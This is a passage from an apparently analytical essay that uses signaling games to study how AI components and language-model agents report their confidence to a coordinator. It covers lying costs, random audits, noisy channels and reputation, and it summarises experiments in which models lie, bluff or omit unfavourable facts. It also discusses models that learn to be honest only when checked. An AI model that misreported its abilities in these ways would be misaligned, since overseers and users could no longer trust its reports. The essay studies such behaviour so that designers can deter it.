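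For b = 0.05 and k = 1, nearly every component adds about 0.05 to its true chance, and the coordinator subtracts it again. In the cheap-talk game, such discounting only led components to exaggerate more. Here each further exaggeration costs more than the last, so the exaggeration stops growing. A component that honestly reported 0.72 would be underrated, because the coordinator would assume its true chance was 0.67. A user who wants to delegate only when the true chance is above 0.7 should set the approval threshold at a reported chance of 0.75.

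Reports cannot exceed 1, which limits how much the best components can exaggerate. In this example, all components with a chance above 0.93 report 1. The coordinator's average loss is still below 0.0001, compared with 0.0159 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. The lying cost also benefits the component, whose average loss is about 0.005, including the cost of its exaggerations, compared with 0.0184 under cheap talk.

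With a lower lying cost of k = 0.1, the exaggeration approaches 0.5 and reports reach the top of the scale at a much lower true chance of success. Every component with a chance above 0.57 claims to be certain of success. Kartik proves that some pooling at the top remains however high the lying cost is, although reports approach the truth as k grows. Full revelation is possible even at tiny lying costs if the scale has no upper limit, but a chance of success cannot exceed 1.

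This model could also explain the experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, in which language models with a bias of b reported ω + b. The game had no lying cost, but a trained reluctance to lie could act as one, and at k = 1 it would produce almost the same reports. However, every language model would need to have the same k, so a simpler explanation is that the language models expected the receiver to take their numbers literally.

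### Random checks

Kartik lists random audits with penalties as one source of lying costs. Suppose the coordinator checks a claim of strength with probability q. If the check shows that the module is weak, the coordinator takes the fallback and the module loses F. A weak module that claims to be strong earns 1 with probability 1 − q and loses F with probability q, so lying does not pay when

(1 − q) ≤ qF.

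If the coordinator checks half of all claims, a penalty of 1 is enough to deter false ones. If it checks one in ten, the penalty must be at least 9, and if it checks one in a hundred, at least 99. This is Spence's condition again, with c_H = 0 and c_L = q(1 + F), the expected loss from a false claim. Large penalties have no downside as long as the checks never make a mistake, because no honest module is penalized.

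The coordinator also has to keep checking. Once all modules report truthfully, each check lowers the coordinator's payoff and finds no lies, so a coordinator that decides case by case will stop checking, and weak modules will start lying again. Suppose a check lowers the payoff by 0.04. Exposing a weak module raises it by 0.4, the difference between the fallback's payoff and a weak module's success rate, so checking is worthwhile only if at least one claim in ten is false. In the resulting equilibrium, weak modules lie one time in nine and the coordinator's average payoff is 0.778. The average would be 0.798 if the coordinator committed in advance to checking 10% of claims, with a penalty of 9. Software makes this commitment easier, since a designer can write the checking rate into the coordinator's code.

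### Evidence that is sometimes wrong

Checking a claim about one's chance of success is harder than checking a fact, because even a strong module fails one time in ten. Suppose the check flags a false claim with probability β and a true one with probability α, and the coordinator treats every flagged claim as false. A weak module that makes the claim loses qβ(1 + F) on average, and a strong one loses qα(1 + F). To deter the weak module, the coordinator must raise its expected loss to 1, which makes the strong module's expected loss α/β.

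With a detector that catches 90% of lies but also flags 30% of true claims, a strong module loses at least a third of what it would earn. A penalty for each failed task works in much the same way, with failure taking the place of the detector's flag. A strong module fails 10% of the time and a weak one 70%, so a penalty of 1.43 per failure is enough to deter the weak module from claiming to be reliable, while the strong one loses an average of 0.14 per task. If the penalty exceeded 10, strong modules would stop making the claim too.

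Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, consider a detector that only warns the receiver and imposes no penalties. Their sender is more hostile than a module that gains from being used, because it always gains when the receiver guesses its type wrongly. A component under an attacker's control might behave this way. The sender has one of two types and sends one of two messages, and the detector raises an alarm with probability β if the message is false and α if it is true.

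No separating equilibrium exists, because the sender would gain by deceiving a receiver that believed it. If one type is much more common, the receiver guesses that type and ignores both message and alarm. Otherwise, both players randomise. Pawlick and colleagues call the share of honest messages the truth-induction rate. An aggressive detector catches lies at a higher rate than it clears true messages, and a conservative detector does the reverse. If the two kinds of wrong guess are equally harmful, the truth-induction rate is β/(α + β) with an aggressive detector and (1 − β)/(2 − α − β) with a conservative one.

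Their formulas give these results when the two types are equally likely:

| Detector | Lies flagged (β) | True messages flagged (α) | Honest messages | Receiver's correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 90% | 30% | 75% | 75% |
| Conservative | 70% | 10% | 25% | 75% |
| Equal error rates | 80% | 20% | 20–80%, depending on the equilibrium | 80% |

The aggressive detector makes messages three times as likely to be honest as the conservative one, but the receiver guesses no better, since it can allow for a sender that usually lies. The receiver does best when the detector's two error rates are equal. Pawlick and colleagues found this pattern in numerical examples but did not prove it. If penalties follow an alarm, the conservative detector is better, because a strong module would lose a seventh of its earnings instead of a third.

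A better detector can even help the deceiver. In the study's application, a network defender disguises some real systems as honeypots, which are decoys for attackers, and some honeypots as real systems. If honeypots are rare and the attacker's detector is poor, the attacker ignores the detector and attacks everything. With a better detector, the attacker has a reason to hold back after an alarm, which spares some of the real systems.

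### Language models with costly claims and limited checks

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested language models in a game called MixTalk, which combines costly claims, checks and penalties. The sender knows 12 or 24 attributes of a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and the receiver has to estimate them all. Tools can check half of the attributes, though some tools are unreliable. The sender pays for each attribute it makes a claim about and can add a short free statement. The receiver pays for each check and can make only two to eight, depending on the variant.

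The sender earns more for accurate estimates of some attributes and for high estimates of others. If a perfect check contradicts any of its claims, it loses its whole reward for that round and still pays for its claims. The researchers paired five models as senders and receivers in 30 variants of the game, with 90 rounds per pairing at each size. The results for 12 attributes were:

| Model | Sender's score | Sender's distortion of checkable attributes | Receiver's score | Receiver's accuracy | Receiver's spending on checks |
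|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

Lying about checkable attributes brought little visible advantage. GPT-5-mini hardly lied about them and scored within 0.02 of the best sender, while Gemini lied about them the most and scored worst. GPT-5-mini was less accurate about the attributes that no tool could check, where its distortion (the weighted distance between claimed and true values) was 0.21. The receivers were about equally accurate, and their scores differed mainly because of what they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini, the only model without extended reasoning, spent so much that its score was negative.

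Mahmud and colleagues changed the rules for one pair, Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, to isolate the effect of credibility. When claims were free and the receiver had no tools, Grok lied much more. When the receiver automatically learned the true value of every disclosed attribute, Grok mostly stopped lying and left out unfavourable attributes instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with this automatic checking and least accurate without tools. The direction of these effects fits the theory, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

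The researchers also told the Grok receiver how often the tournament's most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim, and limited its checks accordingly. In the 24-attribute games, its spending on checks fell by 18.7% and its score rose by 6.5%. This test replayed the senders' original messages, so it could not show whether senders would lie more if the receiver checked less. The condition for random checks suggests they would have a reason to lie more unless the penalty also rose.

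Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, test a similar mechanism with structured explanations. One GPT-4.1 agent plays a trader who proposes a deal, and another plays a risk manager who approves or rejects it. The trader attaches a short text and four claims that the system can check, about its intent, its confidence and whether two measures of risk are within their limits. The risk manager audits the proposal with probability q and then checks up to four of the claims. The trader gains V from an approved deal and loses L if an audit finds a false claim. Misreporting does not pay when

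p(V + L) ≥ V + C_false − C_true,

where p is the probability of detection and the last two terms are the costs of producing a false and a true explanation. If these costs are equal and V is 1, this is the same as the condition for random checks.

The experiment ran 200 rounds for each of five random seeds. About half of the deals were borderline, complying with the limits but within 8% of them. With explanations, the risk manager approved over 96% of borderline deals at every audit rate. Without explanations, it approved about 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited every deal. At an audit rate of 0.3, the two agents' combined payoff was 1.61 with explanations and 0.13 without. Fewer than 1% of the approved deals broke the limits.

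Much of this result follows from the experiment's design. The risk manager was instructed to reject any borderline deal that came without checkable claims, and every borderline deal was compliant, so the correct decision was always to approve them. The experiment shows that structured claims can prevent needless rejections under such rules. It had no condition in which the trader sent only free text, so it doesn't separate the value of the structure from the value of the extra information.

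The evidence that audits deter lies is weaker. In the main robustness test, q was 0.3, V was 1 and L was 2. Even if every audit caught every lie, the left-hand side of the condition would be 0.9 and the right-hand side 1, so a trader that cared only about its payoff would have misreported. With V = 2 and L = 1, the two sides would be 0.9 and 2. Yet only 0.2% and 0.4% of approved deals broke the limits in the two cases. Something other than the expected penalty must have kept the trader from misreporting, perhaps the model's training or the wording of its prompt.

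Bańka and Chudziak also conclude that checking one random claim deters lies as well as checking all four, since bad approvals were about equally rare. But audits of all four claims failed 26% of the time, and audits of one claim never failed. If the trader had behaved the same way in both cases and each claim could fail on its own, audits of one claim should have failed at least 6% of the time. Either the trader became more careful when fewer claims were checked, which would be odd, or some inconsistencies appear only when the risk manager compares two claims.

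### What can a software component lose?

A penalty deters a component only if the component's objective counts it as a loss. Compute is the most obvious candidate for such a penalty, and Bańka and Chudziak include tokens, delay and lost opportunities in the cost of an explanation. But their condition depends only on the difference between C_false and C_true, so demanding longer explanations from every component raises both without deterring false claims. Compute helps if a false claim takes more of it than a true one, as with the trial task. Kartik gives the effort of falsifying accounts as a human example, but a language model may need no more tokens to invent a test log than to copy a real one.

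A component could instead stake credit on its claims and lose it when a check finds a lie. An honest component would get its stake back, so it would lose little if the checks were accurate. The penalty can't exceed the stake, so if a component can stake only four times what it earns from a task, the coordinator would have to check at least one claim in five to deter lying. A new component with no credit to stake could not make a credible claim, however good it was.

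A module can be penalized without any currency by excluding it from future tasks. A module that is strong on half its tasks and reports honestly earns 0.5 per task on average, so a penalty of 9 means excluding it from 18 tasks, or more if it values later earnings less. This works only if its operator cannot restart it under a new name. MixTalk achieves a similar effect within a single round by making the sender's whole reward depend on every checked claim. If the receiver checks a given claim one time in ten, lying about it raises the sender's expected reward only if an unchecked lie would add more than a ninth to the reward for honesty.

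A training penalty lowers the model's reward whenever a check shows that its report was false. The designer can make the penalty as large as necessary, and it works even if the model has no credit or lasting identity. But once training ends, a model with fixed weights loses nothing by lying, so the penalty works only through the habits it instilled, much like the aversion to lying that Kartik cites from experiments with people. Those habits may not extend to claims that the trainer could never check, and a model that can recognise the checked cases may learn to be honest only in those.

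## Can noise make messages more honest?

Costs and penalties change what a component gains by misreporting. A designer can instead leave the payoffs alone and make the channel less reliable. Noise destroys information, but it also weakens the connection between what a component sends and what the coordinator concludes, which can make the component willing to reveal something it would otherwise hide.

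### An unreliable messenger

The standard example, in the economist Roger Myerson's *Communication, correlated equilibria and incentive compatibility* (1994), uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, trace the idea to Myerson's 1991 textbook. But Myerson had already used a game due to Farrell in which substantive communication requires some noise, in *Incentive Constraints and Optimal Communication Systems* (1987).

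Applied to components, the game has a module of type A or type B, with equal probability, and only the module knows which. The coordinator can let it work alone (x), use it under supervision (y) or replace it (z). *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) lists the payoffs, with the module's first and the coordinator's second:

| | x: works alone | y: supervised | z: replaced |
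|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Type B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

Without information, the coordinator chooses y and gets 2, because x and z would each give it 1.5 on average. It prefers x when the probability of type A is above 2/3, and z when it is below 1/3.

Over a perfect channel, truthful reports are not an equilibrium. The coordinator would replace type B, which would then earn 0 when it could earn 1 by claiming to be type A. Partial revelation is not an equilibrium either. If the coordinator responded differently to different messages, those that raised the probability of type A would lead to x or y, and those that lowered it would lead to y or z. Type A would send only messages that raised the probability. Messages that lowered it would then come only from type B, so the coordinator would answer them with z, and type B would stop sending them. The coordinator therefore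 chooses y in every equilibrium.

Now suppose the channel loses half of all messages and the coordinator cannot tell a lost message from silence. Type A sends a message and type B stays silent. If the message arrives, the coordinator knows that the module is type A and chooses x. If nothing arrives, the module may be type B, or it may be type A with a lost message. The probability of type A is then

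(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½) = 1/3.

At that probability y and z both give the coordinator 2, so choosing y is a best response. Type A earns 1 on average by sending and 0 by staying silent, so it sends. Type B earns 2 by staying silent. Sending would get it x half the time and y otherwise, for an average of 1.5, so it has no reason to imitate type A. The coordinator now gets 2.5 on average from type A and 2 from type B, or 2.25 overall. The module's average payoff rises from 1 to 1.5.

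The noise encourages honesty by protecting type B from replacement. Over a perfect channel, silence would prove that the module was type B, and the coordinator would replace it. When messages can be lost, silence is ambiguous enough that the coordinator keeps the module under supervision instead, so type B doesn't need to lie.

The coordinator's payoff depends on the loss rate. If the channel delivers a fraction d of messages, the payoff is 2 + d/2 for d up to 1/2. Above 1/2, the coordinator would choose z after silence if type B never sent the message, so type B sometimes sends it. The payoff is then 3 − 1.5d, which falls back to 2 at d = 2/3. Above 2/3, the coordinator always chooses y again. Babbling is still an equilibrium at every loss rate.

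A mediator, a third party that hears the module report its type and then recommends an action to the coordinator, can do better than a lossy channel. Suppose that when the module reports type A, the mediator recommends x with probability 2/3 and y with probability 1/3. When the module reports type B, the mediator recommends y with probability 2/3 and z with probability 1/3. Type B earns 4/3 whether it tells the truth or lies, while type A earns 4/3 by telling the truth and loses 1/3 by lying. The coordinator has no reason to disobey and gets 2.5. The module reports truthfully, and the mediator adds the noise afterwards.

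### How much can noise improve cheap talk?

Blume and colleagues added noise to Crawford and Sobel's game, in which every chance of success ω is equally likely and the component wants b more reliance than the coordinator does. With some probability, the channel replaces the component's message with a random one. They prove that for almost every bias b below one half, small enough noise allows an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium without noise. Their construction works equally well if the channel loses messages instead of replacing them.

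At b = 0.3, messages sent over a noiseless channel convey nothing, and the coordinator's loss is 0.0833. Now suppose the channel loses 13.5% of messages. Components with a chance of success below 0.133 stay silent, and all others send the same message. When the message arrives, the coordinator sets reliance at 0.567, the average chance of success among components that send it. The coordinator receives nothing if a weak component stays silent (probability 0.133) or a message is lost (probability 0.117), and it then sets reliance at 0.3. For a component at the boundary, the ideal reliance is 0.433, halfway between 0.3 and 0.567, so it is indifferent between sending and staying silent. Weaker components prefer silence, and stronger ones prefer to send. The coordinator's loss falls to 0.07.

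Noise helps only if its benefit outweighs the harm from messages going astray and from the coordinator being unable to tell which ones did. Blume and colleagues separate these two harms in an example with b = 0.1 and one message in 126 going astray. Without noise, the best equilibrium has two intervals and a loss of 0.0308. Noise makes three intervals possible, which would reduce the loss to 0.0280 if the coordinator received every message correctly. Errors raise the loss to 0.0285, and the coordinator's inability to recognise them raises it to 0.0300.

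Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, found the limit of what any such arrangement can achieve. In their model, a mediator hears the component privately and can make any recommendation, random or not, which the coordinator can ignore. Let D be the coordinator's average loss, L₀ the loss of a component with no chance of success, and E[aω] the average of reliance times chance of success.

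The coordinator follows a recommendation only if it equals the average ω of the components that receive it. This requirement gives D = 1/3 − E[aω] and makes the component's average loss D + b². The component reports truthfully only if its loss changes with ω at the rate −2(ā − ω − b), where ā is the average reliance it gets at ω. Adding up these changes from ω = 0 and averaging over components gives

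D + b² = L₀ + b − 2/3 + 2E[aω].

Substituting for E[aω] leaves

D = [b(1 − b) + L₀] / 3.

Since L₀ cannot be negative, the coordinator's loss is at least b(1 − b)/3 for any b below one half. It reaches that bound only if a component with no chance of success gets exactly the reliance it wants, which is b. In the example with b = 0.3, silence leads to a reliance of 0.3, so the lossy channel is already as good as the best mediator. The bound can be compared with the best noiseless equilibrium:

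| Bias b | Loss without noise | Loss with the best noise | Share of messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.14% |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.8% |
| 0.125 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 6.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 13.5% |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 19.6% |

The gain is small at low bias because noise can only remove L₀, which is already small. In the best noiseless equilibrium, L₀ is at most b², so noise lowers the coordinator's loss by at most b²/3, while the part it cannot remove is close to b/3. At b = 0.05, a component with no chance of success has an ideal reliance of 0.05 and gets 0.067 without noise, so L₀ is about 0.0003. When b is 1/(2N²) for a whole number N above 1, such as 0.125, the lowest interval already gives that component its ideal reliance, so noise cannot help.

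It is also easy to add too much noise when the bias is low. At b = 0.05, losing more than about 0.34% of messages makes this kind of equilibrium worse than noiseless talk. Blume and colleagues show that when the bias is between 0.25 and 0.5, some equilibrium beats noiseless talk at any loss rate below 100%, because noiseless talk conveys no information at those biases.

Goltsman and colleagues explain that a useful mediator has to randomise, because if it only relayed or withheld information, the component could do the same by itself. For biases up to 1/8, the two players don't need a mediator. They can talk in two rounds and generate the randomness jointly, through messages that neither can use to control the outcome. For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no fixed number of rounds achieves the bound.

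### Noise between partners with the same goal

If the component and the coordinator want the same thing, there is no conflict of interest for noise to reduce. In the uniform game with b = 0, noiseless talk can reveal ω exactly. A channel that replaces a fraction ε of messages with random ones raises the coordinator's loss from zero to at least ε/12, because a replaced message leaves the coordinator with only the prior.

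Noise can also make honest partners exaggerate. Suppose a tenth of messages are random and a component with a 0.9 chance of success reports 0.9. The coordinator allows for a possible error by moving its estimate towards one half, to 0.86. The component would do better to report about 0.944, which would bring the estimate to 0.9. Reporting the literal truth is therefore not an equilibrium, even though neither side wants to deceive the other.

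In Blume and colleagues' remedy, the component uses only a tiny part of the available message space. A random replacement then almost always falls outside that part, and the coordinator recognises it as an error. A checksum does much the same in software. Spare messages matter when the vocabulary is small. With eleven possible chances of success (0%, 10% and so on up to 100%) and only eleven messages, full separation is possible only if the error rate is at most one in nine. With enough extra messages, it is possible at any error rate below 100%.

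Hernández and von Stengel (2014), in *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels*, study which codes a sender and receiver would keep using over a noisy channel if each could change its own strategy. The sender encodes one of several states, the receiver decodes what arrives, and both gain only if the decoded state is correct. They call a code a Nash code if the sender has no reason to change it when the receiver decodes optimally.

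A code can fail this test when the channel has three or more symbols. Suppose a component uses "yes" for a strong result and "no" for a weak one, each equally likely, and leaves "maybe" unused. The channel turns "yes" into "no" 20% of the time and into "maybe" another 20%. It turns "no" into "yes" 10% of the time and into "maybe" another 10%, and never alters "maybe". The coordinator should read "maybe" as strong, because it is more often a garbled "yes" than a garbled "no". A component with a strong result then does better by sending "maybe", which the coordinator always reads as strong, than by sending "yes", which it reads as strong 80% of the time.

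This deviation helps both players, and Hernández and von Stengel show that a code is stable if the receiver could not gain from changing any single codeword. They also prove that when messages are made of bits with independent errors, every code is stable (a "Nash code"), however unreliable it is, as long as the receiver breaks ties consistently. A stable protocol between components may therefore still be a poor one. *Nash Equilibrium and information transmission coding and decoding rules* shows that the usual way of building codes in information theory doesn't guarantee stability, since the sender or receiver may gain by departing from the prescribed rule.

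These results assume that both players know the error rates. *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (2023) studies players who do not know these rates, each trying to limit its worst-case loss. This uncertainty hinders efficient communication even though the players share a goal.

### Can a test be too precise?

Noise can also affect a costly signal, such as the score on a test that a component must pass before the coordinator will use it. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) shows that a more precise score can backfire because it changes which components try to pass. If components behaved the same way whatever the test, more precision could only help.

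In the model, a component of ability θ can put effort e into a test, which lowers its payoff by e/θ. Its score is its effort plus a random error. The coordinator approves components that score above a standard, but would reject every component if it had no scores. Approval adds 1 to any component's payoff, but the coordinator benefits only if the component is good, meaning that θ is high enough. When the test is precise, there is an equilibrium in which all good components and some bad ones put in effort.

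Making the test more precise helps directly because fewer components pass by luck without making an effort, and fewer fail by bad luck after making one. But it also makes effort more likely to lead to approval, so more bad components make an effort. Once the test is precise, further precision does little to reduce the role of luck but still increases the number of bad components that make an effort.

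Suppose, for example, that ability is uniform between 1 and 2, that an approved component is worth θ − 1.6 to the coordinator, and that the errors follow a double exponential distribution. The equilibrium in which components make an effort then changes as follows:

| Average size of the error | Lowest ability that makes an effort | Coordinator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.035 |
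| 0.4 | 1.47 | 0.042 |
| 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.026 |
| Close to 0 | 1.26 | 0.021 |

Removing the last of the noise reduces the coordinator's loss from lucky and unlucky results by about 0.002, but it also leads the coordinator to approve more bad components, which increases its loss by about 0.006.

The coordinator could avoid this by committing to a higher standard. In the example, a nearly noiseless test with a fixed standard of 1.6 would attract only good components and give the coordinator 0.08. Without a commitment, the coordinator would not keep to that standard. If only good components made an effort, a score just below 1.6 would also come from a good component, so the coordinator would accept it. Bad components would then find the test worth taking. Si and Zhou prove that with commitment, greater precision always helps.

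Here every component benefits from approval, and noise helps only by making imitation less rewarding. In noisy cheap talk, noise instead brings the players' preferred actions closer together for weak components.

### Randomness chosen by the sender

A component could also add noise itself, by choosing at random between messages. In Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel's *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (2026), the sender announces a reporting policy before it learns its type and cannot depart from it later. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. The study distinguishes three informative kinds of policy:

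- A revealing policy gives every type its own message.
- A hiding policy assigns one message to each type but makes some types share.
- A misinforming policy makes some type choose at random between messages, at least one of which another type also sends.

The earlier example of a two-type module that earns 1 for every use shows why a sender might benefit from randomising. The coordinator uses the module only if it is strong with probability at least 2/3.

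| Committed policy | Module's payoff | Coordinator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both types always report "high" | 0 | 0.7 |
| Each type reports truthfully | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Strong reports "high"; weak reports "high" half the time | 0.75 | 0.7 |

Under the last policy, a "high" comes from a strong module with probability exactly 2/3. This leaves the coordinator indifferent and, by assumption, it then does what the sender prefers. A module that could commit but not randomise would tell the truth, because that is its best deterministic policy. Being able to randomise lets it mislead the coordinator just often enough that the coordinator gains nothing from communication.

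Kazıklı and colleagues work out when a randomised policy beats every deterministic one for a receiver that tries to identify the sender's type. In this example, randomising helps because the module's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when the coordinator's belief reaches 2/3. The researchers prove that if the sender's expected payoff has no such jumps, its best policy is to reveal either everything or nothing. If the players' interests are completely opposed, the sender reveals nothing.

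All of this depends on commitment, without which the coordinator ignores this module's reports. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, places noisy channels between commitment and no commitment, because the sender commits to the channel's design but can still choose what to send through it. A model with fixed weights that the coordinator has tested thoroughly comes close to full commitment. Making such a model's output deterministic would not reliably prevent misinformation, since it could still report "high" on half of its weak tasks based on an irrelevant detail of the input.

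### When should a designer add noise?

Noise helps only if a component would otherwise withhold information for strategic reasons. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested language models in the Crawford–Sobel game and found that they revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. Noise would have made these models' reports worse without getting the models to reveal more. Before adding noise, a designer should check whether a component's reports become vaguer as its interests diverge from the coordinator's.

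The bias also has to be substantial, and the designer has to know roughly how large it is. In the uniform game, the best noise reduces the coordinator's loss by more than 10% only when b is between about 0.19 and 0.34. Even in that range, reducing the bias is usually better. At b = 0.3, noise can lower the loss from 0.083 to 0.07, but halving the component's usage fee would halve b and lower the loss to 0.043 without any noise.

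If the designer can fix the coordinator's behaviour in code, noise is unnecessary. Goltsman and colleagues prove that the best binding rule in the uniform game uses no randomness. Under that rule, the coordinator gives the component whatever reliance it asks for, up to a cap of 1 − b. The coordinator's average loss is b² − 4b³/3. At b = 0.3 this is 0.054, compared with 0.07 under the best noise, and at b = 0.05 it is 0.0023, compared with 0.0158. For the same reason, a fixed standard is better than a deliberately blurred test score. Noise is more useful when a human user or another model makes the final decision and cannot credibly promise to follow such a rule.

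Finally, noise helps only if neither side can undo it. In Myerson's game, a module that could send its message twice would raise the chance of delivery from 50% to 75%. If the coordinator saw only whether anything had arrived, it would then go back to choosing y every time. A delivery log would be just as damaging, because the coordinator could tell a lost message from silence and would replace every module that had sent nothing. Ordinary software retries and logs failed messages, so a designer who wants noise would have to draw it once per report, in a part of the system that neither the component nor the coordinator can inspect.

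## Does a track record keep confidence reports honest?

Logs that would undo deliberate noise can also show the coordinator what each component claimed and how its work turned out. A component that expects more work from the same coordinator then has a reason to protect that record.

### The value of future work

In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel showed that a sender in a repeated relationship may communicate more honestly in order to build credibility. The module that earns 1 for every use illustrates the idea. Suppose it faces an endless series of tasks, is strong on half of them, and values a fee on the next task at a fraction γ of a fee on this one. The coordinator acts on "high" until a task it has handed over fails, and it ignores the module from then on. An honest module earns a fee on half its tasks and loses the coordinator's trust on one task in twenty, so the value V of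 its position satisfies

V = 0.5 + 0.95γV.

A weak module that reports "high" gains 1 now but loses its position with probability 0.7. It does not benefit from lying if 0.7γV is at least 1, which requires γ to be at least 0.77. The coordinator's threat to stop listening is credible because babbling is an equilibrium on every later task. But the coordinator can't distinguish a lie from bad luck, so it eventually dismisses honest modules too, after 20 tasks on average.

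The argument also depends on uncertainty about which task is the last. If both sides know, the module has nothing to lose by misreporting on that task, so the coordinator ignores its report. The module then has nothing to lose on the task before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier task. Economists' models of reputation avoid this problem by assuming that the receiver is unsure what kind of sender it faces. If some senders always tell the truth, others may gain by imitating them for a while.

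### Wanting to look able

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen argued in their work on reputational cheap talk (2006) that wanting a reputation for ability can make reports less honest. In their model, a sender that cares only about how able it appears slants its reports towards what the receiver already believes.

Suppose a diagnostic module reports the chance that fault A rather than fault B caused a crash. Fault A causes 80% of crashes. An able module's evidence points to the right fault 90% of the time, and a poor module's only half the time. Nothing indicates which kind this module is, and both are equally likely, so its evidence has a 70% chance of being right. Its honest report is a 90% chance of fault A if the evidence points to A, and 63% if the evidence points to B.

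The coordinator later learns the true cause. If it treats the reports as honest, it can infer which way the module's evidence pointed. Its rating of the module, meaning the probability it assigns to the module being able, then rises from 0.5 to 0.64 if the evidence was right and falls to 0.17 if it was wrong. When the evidence points to B, the module still puts the probability of A at 63%. Its expected rating is 0.47 if it reports 90%, but only 0.34 if it honestly reports 63%. It therefore reports 90%, which hides the evidence that would have been most useful to the coordinator. In this example, the module reports honestly only if the rarer fault causes at least 30% of crashes.

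Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, explain that this incentive rules out truthful equilibria in a wide class of settings when the sender's payoff is the receiver's opinion itself. They show that truthful reporting can become possible again when the receiver uses its opinion to choose between two senders. One sender, the expert, knows the state ω, a number between −1 and 1 with all values equally likely. The other is an impostor who knows nothing about ω. Each sender knows which of them is the expert, and each wants only to be chosen.

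The judge does not observe ω or know which sender is the expert. It sees both messages and a private estimate that is within a known margin of ω. Any message further than that margin from the estimate must come from the impostor. If both messages are within the margin, the judge considers each sender equally likely to be the expert.

With a margin of 0.2, an impostor who claims that ω is 0 passes the test 20% of the time, while one who claims that ω is 1 passes only 10% of the time. So if the judge tossed a coin whenever both messages passed, the impostor would favour moderate claims. In the judge's best equilibrium, the judge instead leans towards the more extreme message, which removes the advantage of moderate claims without reducing the judge's chance of picking the expert. The impostor's messages then have the same distribution as the true answers, and the expert tells the truth. At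 this margin the judge picks the expert about 91% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that the judge could not do better by committing to any other procedure in advance.

The main application is to human raters who compare the answers of two chatbots. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that one sender is better informed than the other. In some extensions of the model, the impostor shifts towards moderate claims, but the expert remains truthful. The method requires both senders to describe the same fact. Two components that report their own chances of success describe different facts, so the coordinator cannot test one report against the other in this way.

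### A game with hidden honesty and hidden ability

Arghal and colleagues study such confidence reports in the Confidence Game, which adds a track record to the user's decision whether to delegate a task or do it herself. The game has two rounds. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic agent reports whatever maximises its fees. Agents of both types can be able or less able, and an able agent finds more of its tasks easy. The user doesn't know whether an agent is honest or how able it is. Only the agent sees whether a task is easy or hard, and it then reports its confidence as "high" or "low".

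In their experiment, the agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. The user is better off delegating when the chance of success is above 60%. The agent earns its fee whether or not it succeeds, and the user sees how well it performs only if she delegates. An agent that expects to fail can therefore protect its record by reporting "low" confidence, so that the user does the task herself.

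Suppose strategic agents also told the truth. Every "high" would come from an easy task, so the user would blame any failure on bad luck and her opinion of the agent would not change. An agent with a hard task could therefore report "high", take the fee and fail without consequence. A truthful "low" would cost it the fee and also damage its reputation, because less able agents get hard tasks more often. If the user started out 50% sure that the agent was able, her belief would fall to 20% after "low" and rise to 80% after "high". Honest reporting by strategic agents is therefore not an equilibrium in either round.

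In the last round, strategic agents have no future to protect. If the user acts on "high", they report it on every task. She may still do well to delegate, because honest agents send "high" only on easy tasks. If a share g of tasks is easy and a share h of agents is honest, the odds that a "high" comes from an easy task are

g / [(1 − g)(1 − h)].

The chance of success reaches 60% only if these odds are at least 1.8. If half of all tasks are easy, that requires at least 44% of agents to be honest. If the user rates the agent's ability highly enough and is not too sure of its honesty, there is also an equilibrium in which she delegates to it no matter what it reports.

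### How much bluffing a reputation allows

In the first round, the agent gives the current fee a weight of δ and the next fee a weight of 1 − δ. Suppose the user delegates only after "high", and strategic agents bluff, meaning that they report "high" on every hard task. A "low" then proves that the agent is honest and secures the next fee. A bluff earns the current fee but may cost the next one. The risk depends on what the user believed at the start, which Arghal and colleagues divide into three regions:

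| Region | User's trust after a success | User's trust after a failure | When a strategic agent always bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Survives | Survives | At any δ |
| Fragile | Survives | Lost | δ/(1 − δ) > 1 − ρ |
| Exposed | Lost | Lost | δ/(1 − δ) > 1 |

Here ρ is the chance of success on a hard task. In the fragile region, a bluff earns δ now and keeps the next fee with probability ρ, while a truthful "low" earns 1 − δ later. The bluff is better when

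δ + ρ(1 − δ) > 1 − δ,

which gives the condition in the table. Arghal and colleagues call this the myopia threshold. With ρ = 0.15, an agent in the fragile region always bluffs if δ is above 0.46. In the exposed region, a bluff simply exchanges the next fee for the current one, so the agent always bluffs if it gives the current fee more weight.

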